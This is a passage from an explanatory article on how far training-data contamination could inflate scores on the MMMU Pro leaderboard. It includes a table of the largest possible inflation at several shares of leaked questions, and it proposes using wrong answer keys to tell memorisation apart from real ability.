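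The two positions are compatible because a few points of inflation are too small to explain the 25-point gain from the best models of 2024 to those of 2026, but can easily change which of two leading models ranks first.

### What a score of 90% can hide

On the *MMMU Pro* leaderboard of Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score, 90.64%, as of 1 September 2026. Claude Opus 5 follows with 89.88% and Claude Fable 5 with 89.31%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because it is saturated, so the leaderboard doesn't include later models.

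These scores come from the four-option version, which is easier than the official combination of ten options and screenshots. GPT-4o's 64.0% on the leaderboard is close to the 64.7% that Yue and colleagues reported for their four-option version. Vals AI notes that the leading models have slightly surpassed the best human experts, who scored 88.6%, but the human score comes from the original MMMU, so people and models did not take the same test.

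Memorization alone is unlikely to account for the rise from 64.0% to 90.64%. A model no better than GPT-4o would need to have memorized 74% of the questions perfectly to gain 26.6 points (0.266 / 0.360). That is possible, since Anthropic found that a large fraction of the images had entered the training data of Claude Mythos Preview. But many of those images may have been included without their answers, and models have improved on exams that can't have been in their training data.

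A high ceiling score limits inflation if the model really is that good. A model that would score 88% without exposure can gain at most 12 points, and only if it has seen every question. But the published score doesn't reveal what the model would have scored without exposure. Solving the first formula for inflation in terms of the published score S gives

inflation = c(m − S) / (1 − c).

The next table applies this to a score of 90.64%, assuming perfect recall of the seen questions (m = 1).

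| Share of questions seen | Largest possible inflation (points) | Score without exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 89.6% |
| 25% | 3.1 | 87.5% |
| 50% | 9.4 | 81.3% |
| 75% | 28.1 | 62.6% |

The inflation is negligible if only a small part of the benchmark leaked, but a much weaker model could have scored 90.64% if most of it did.

Even a small amount of inflation could change the ranking at the top of this leaderboard. The top ten models are within 2.4 points of each other, or about 42 of the 1,730 questions, and Vals AI reports a standard deviation of about 1 point for each score. The tenth-place model could reach first place by memorizing the answers to about 42 questions it would otherwise have missed, which is too few for most of the contamination tests to detect.

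Questions with wrong answer keys could help distinguish memorization from ability. A capable model should answer correctly and be marked wrong, whereas a model that has memorized the key may repeat its error. Experts could recheck the questions that the leading models still disagree on and count how often each model's answer matches a mistaken key.
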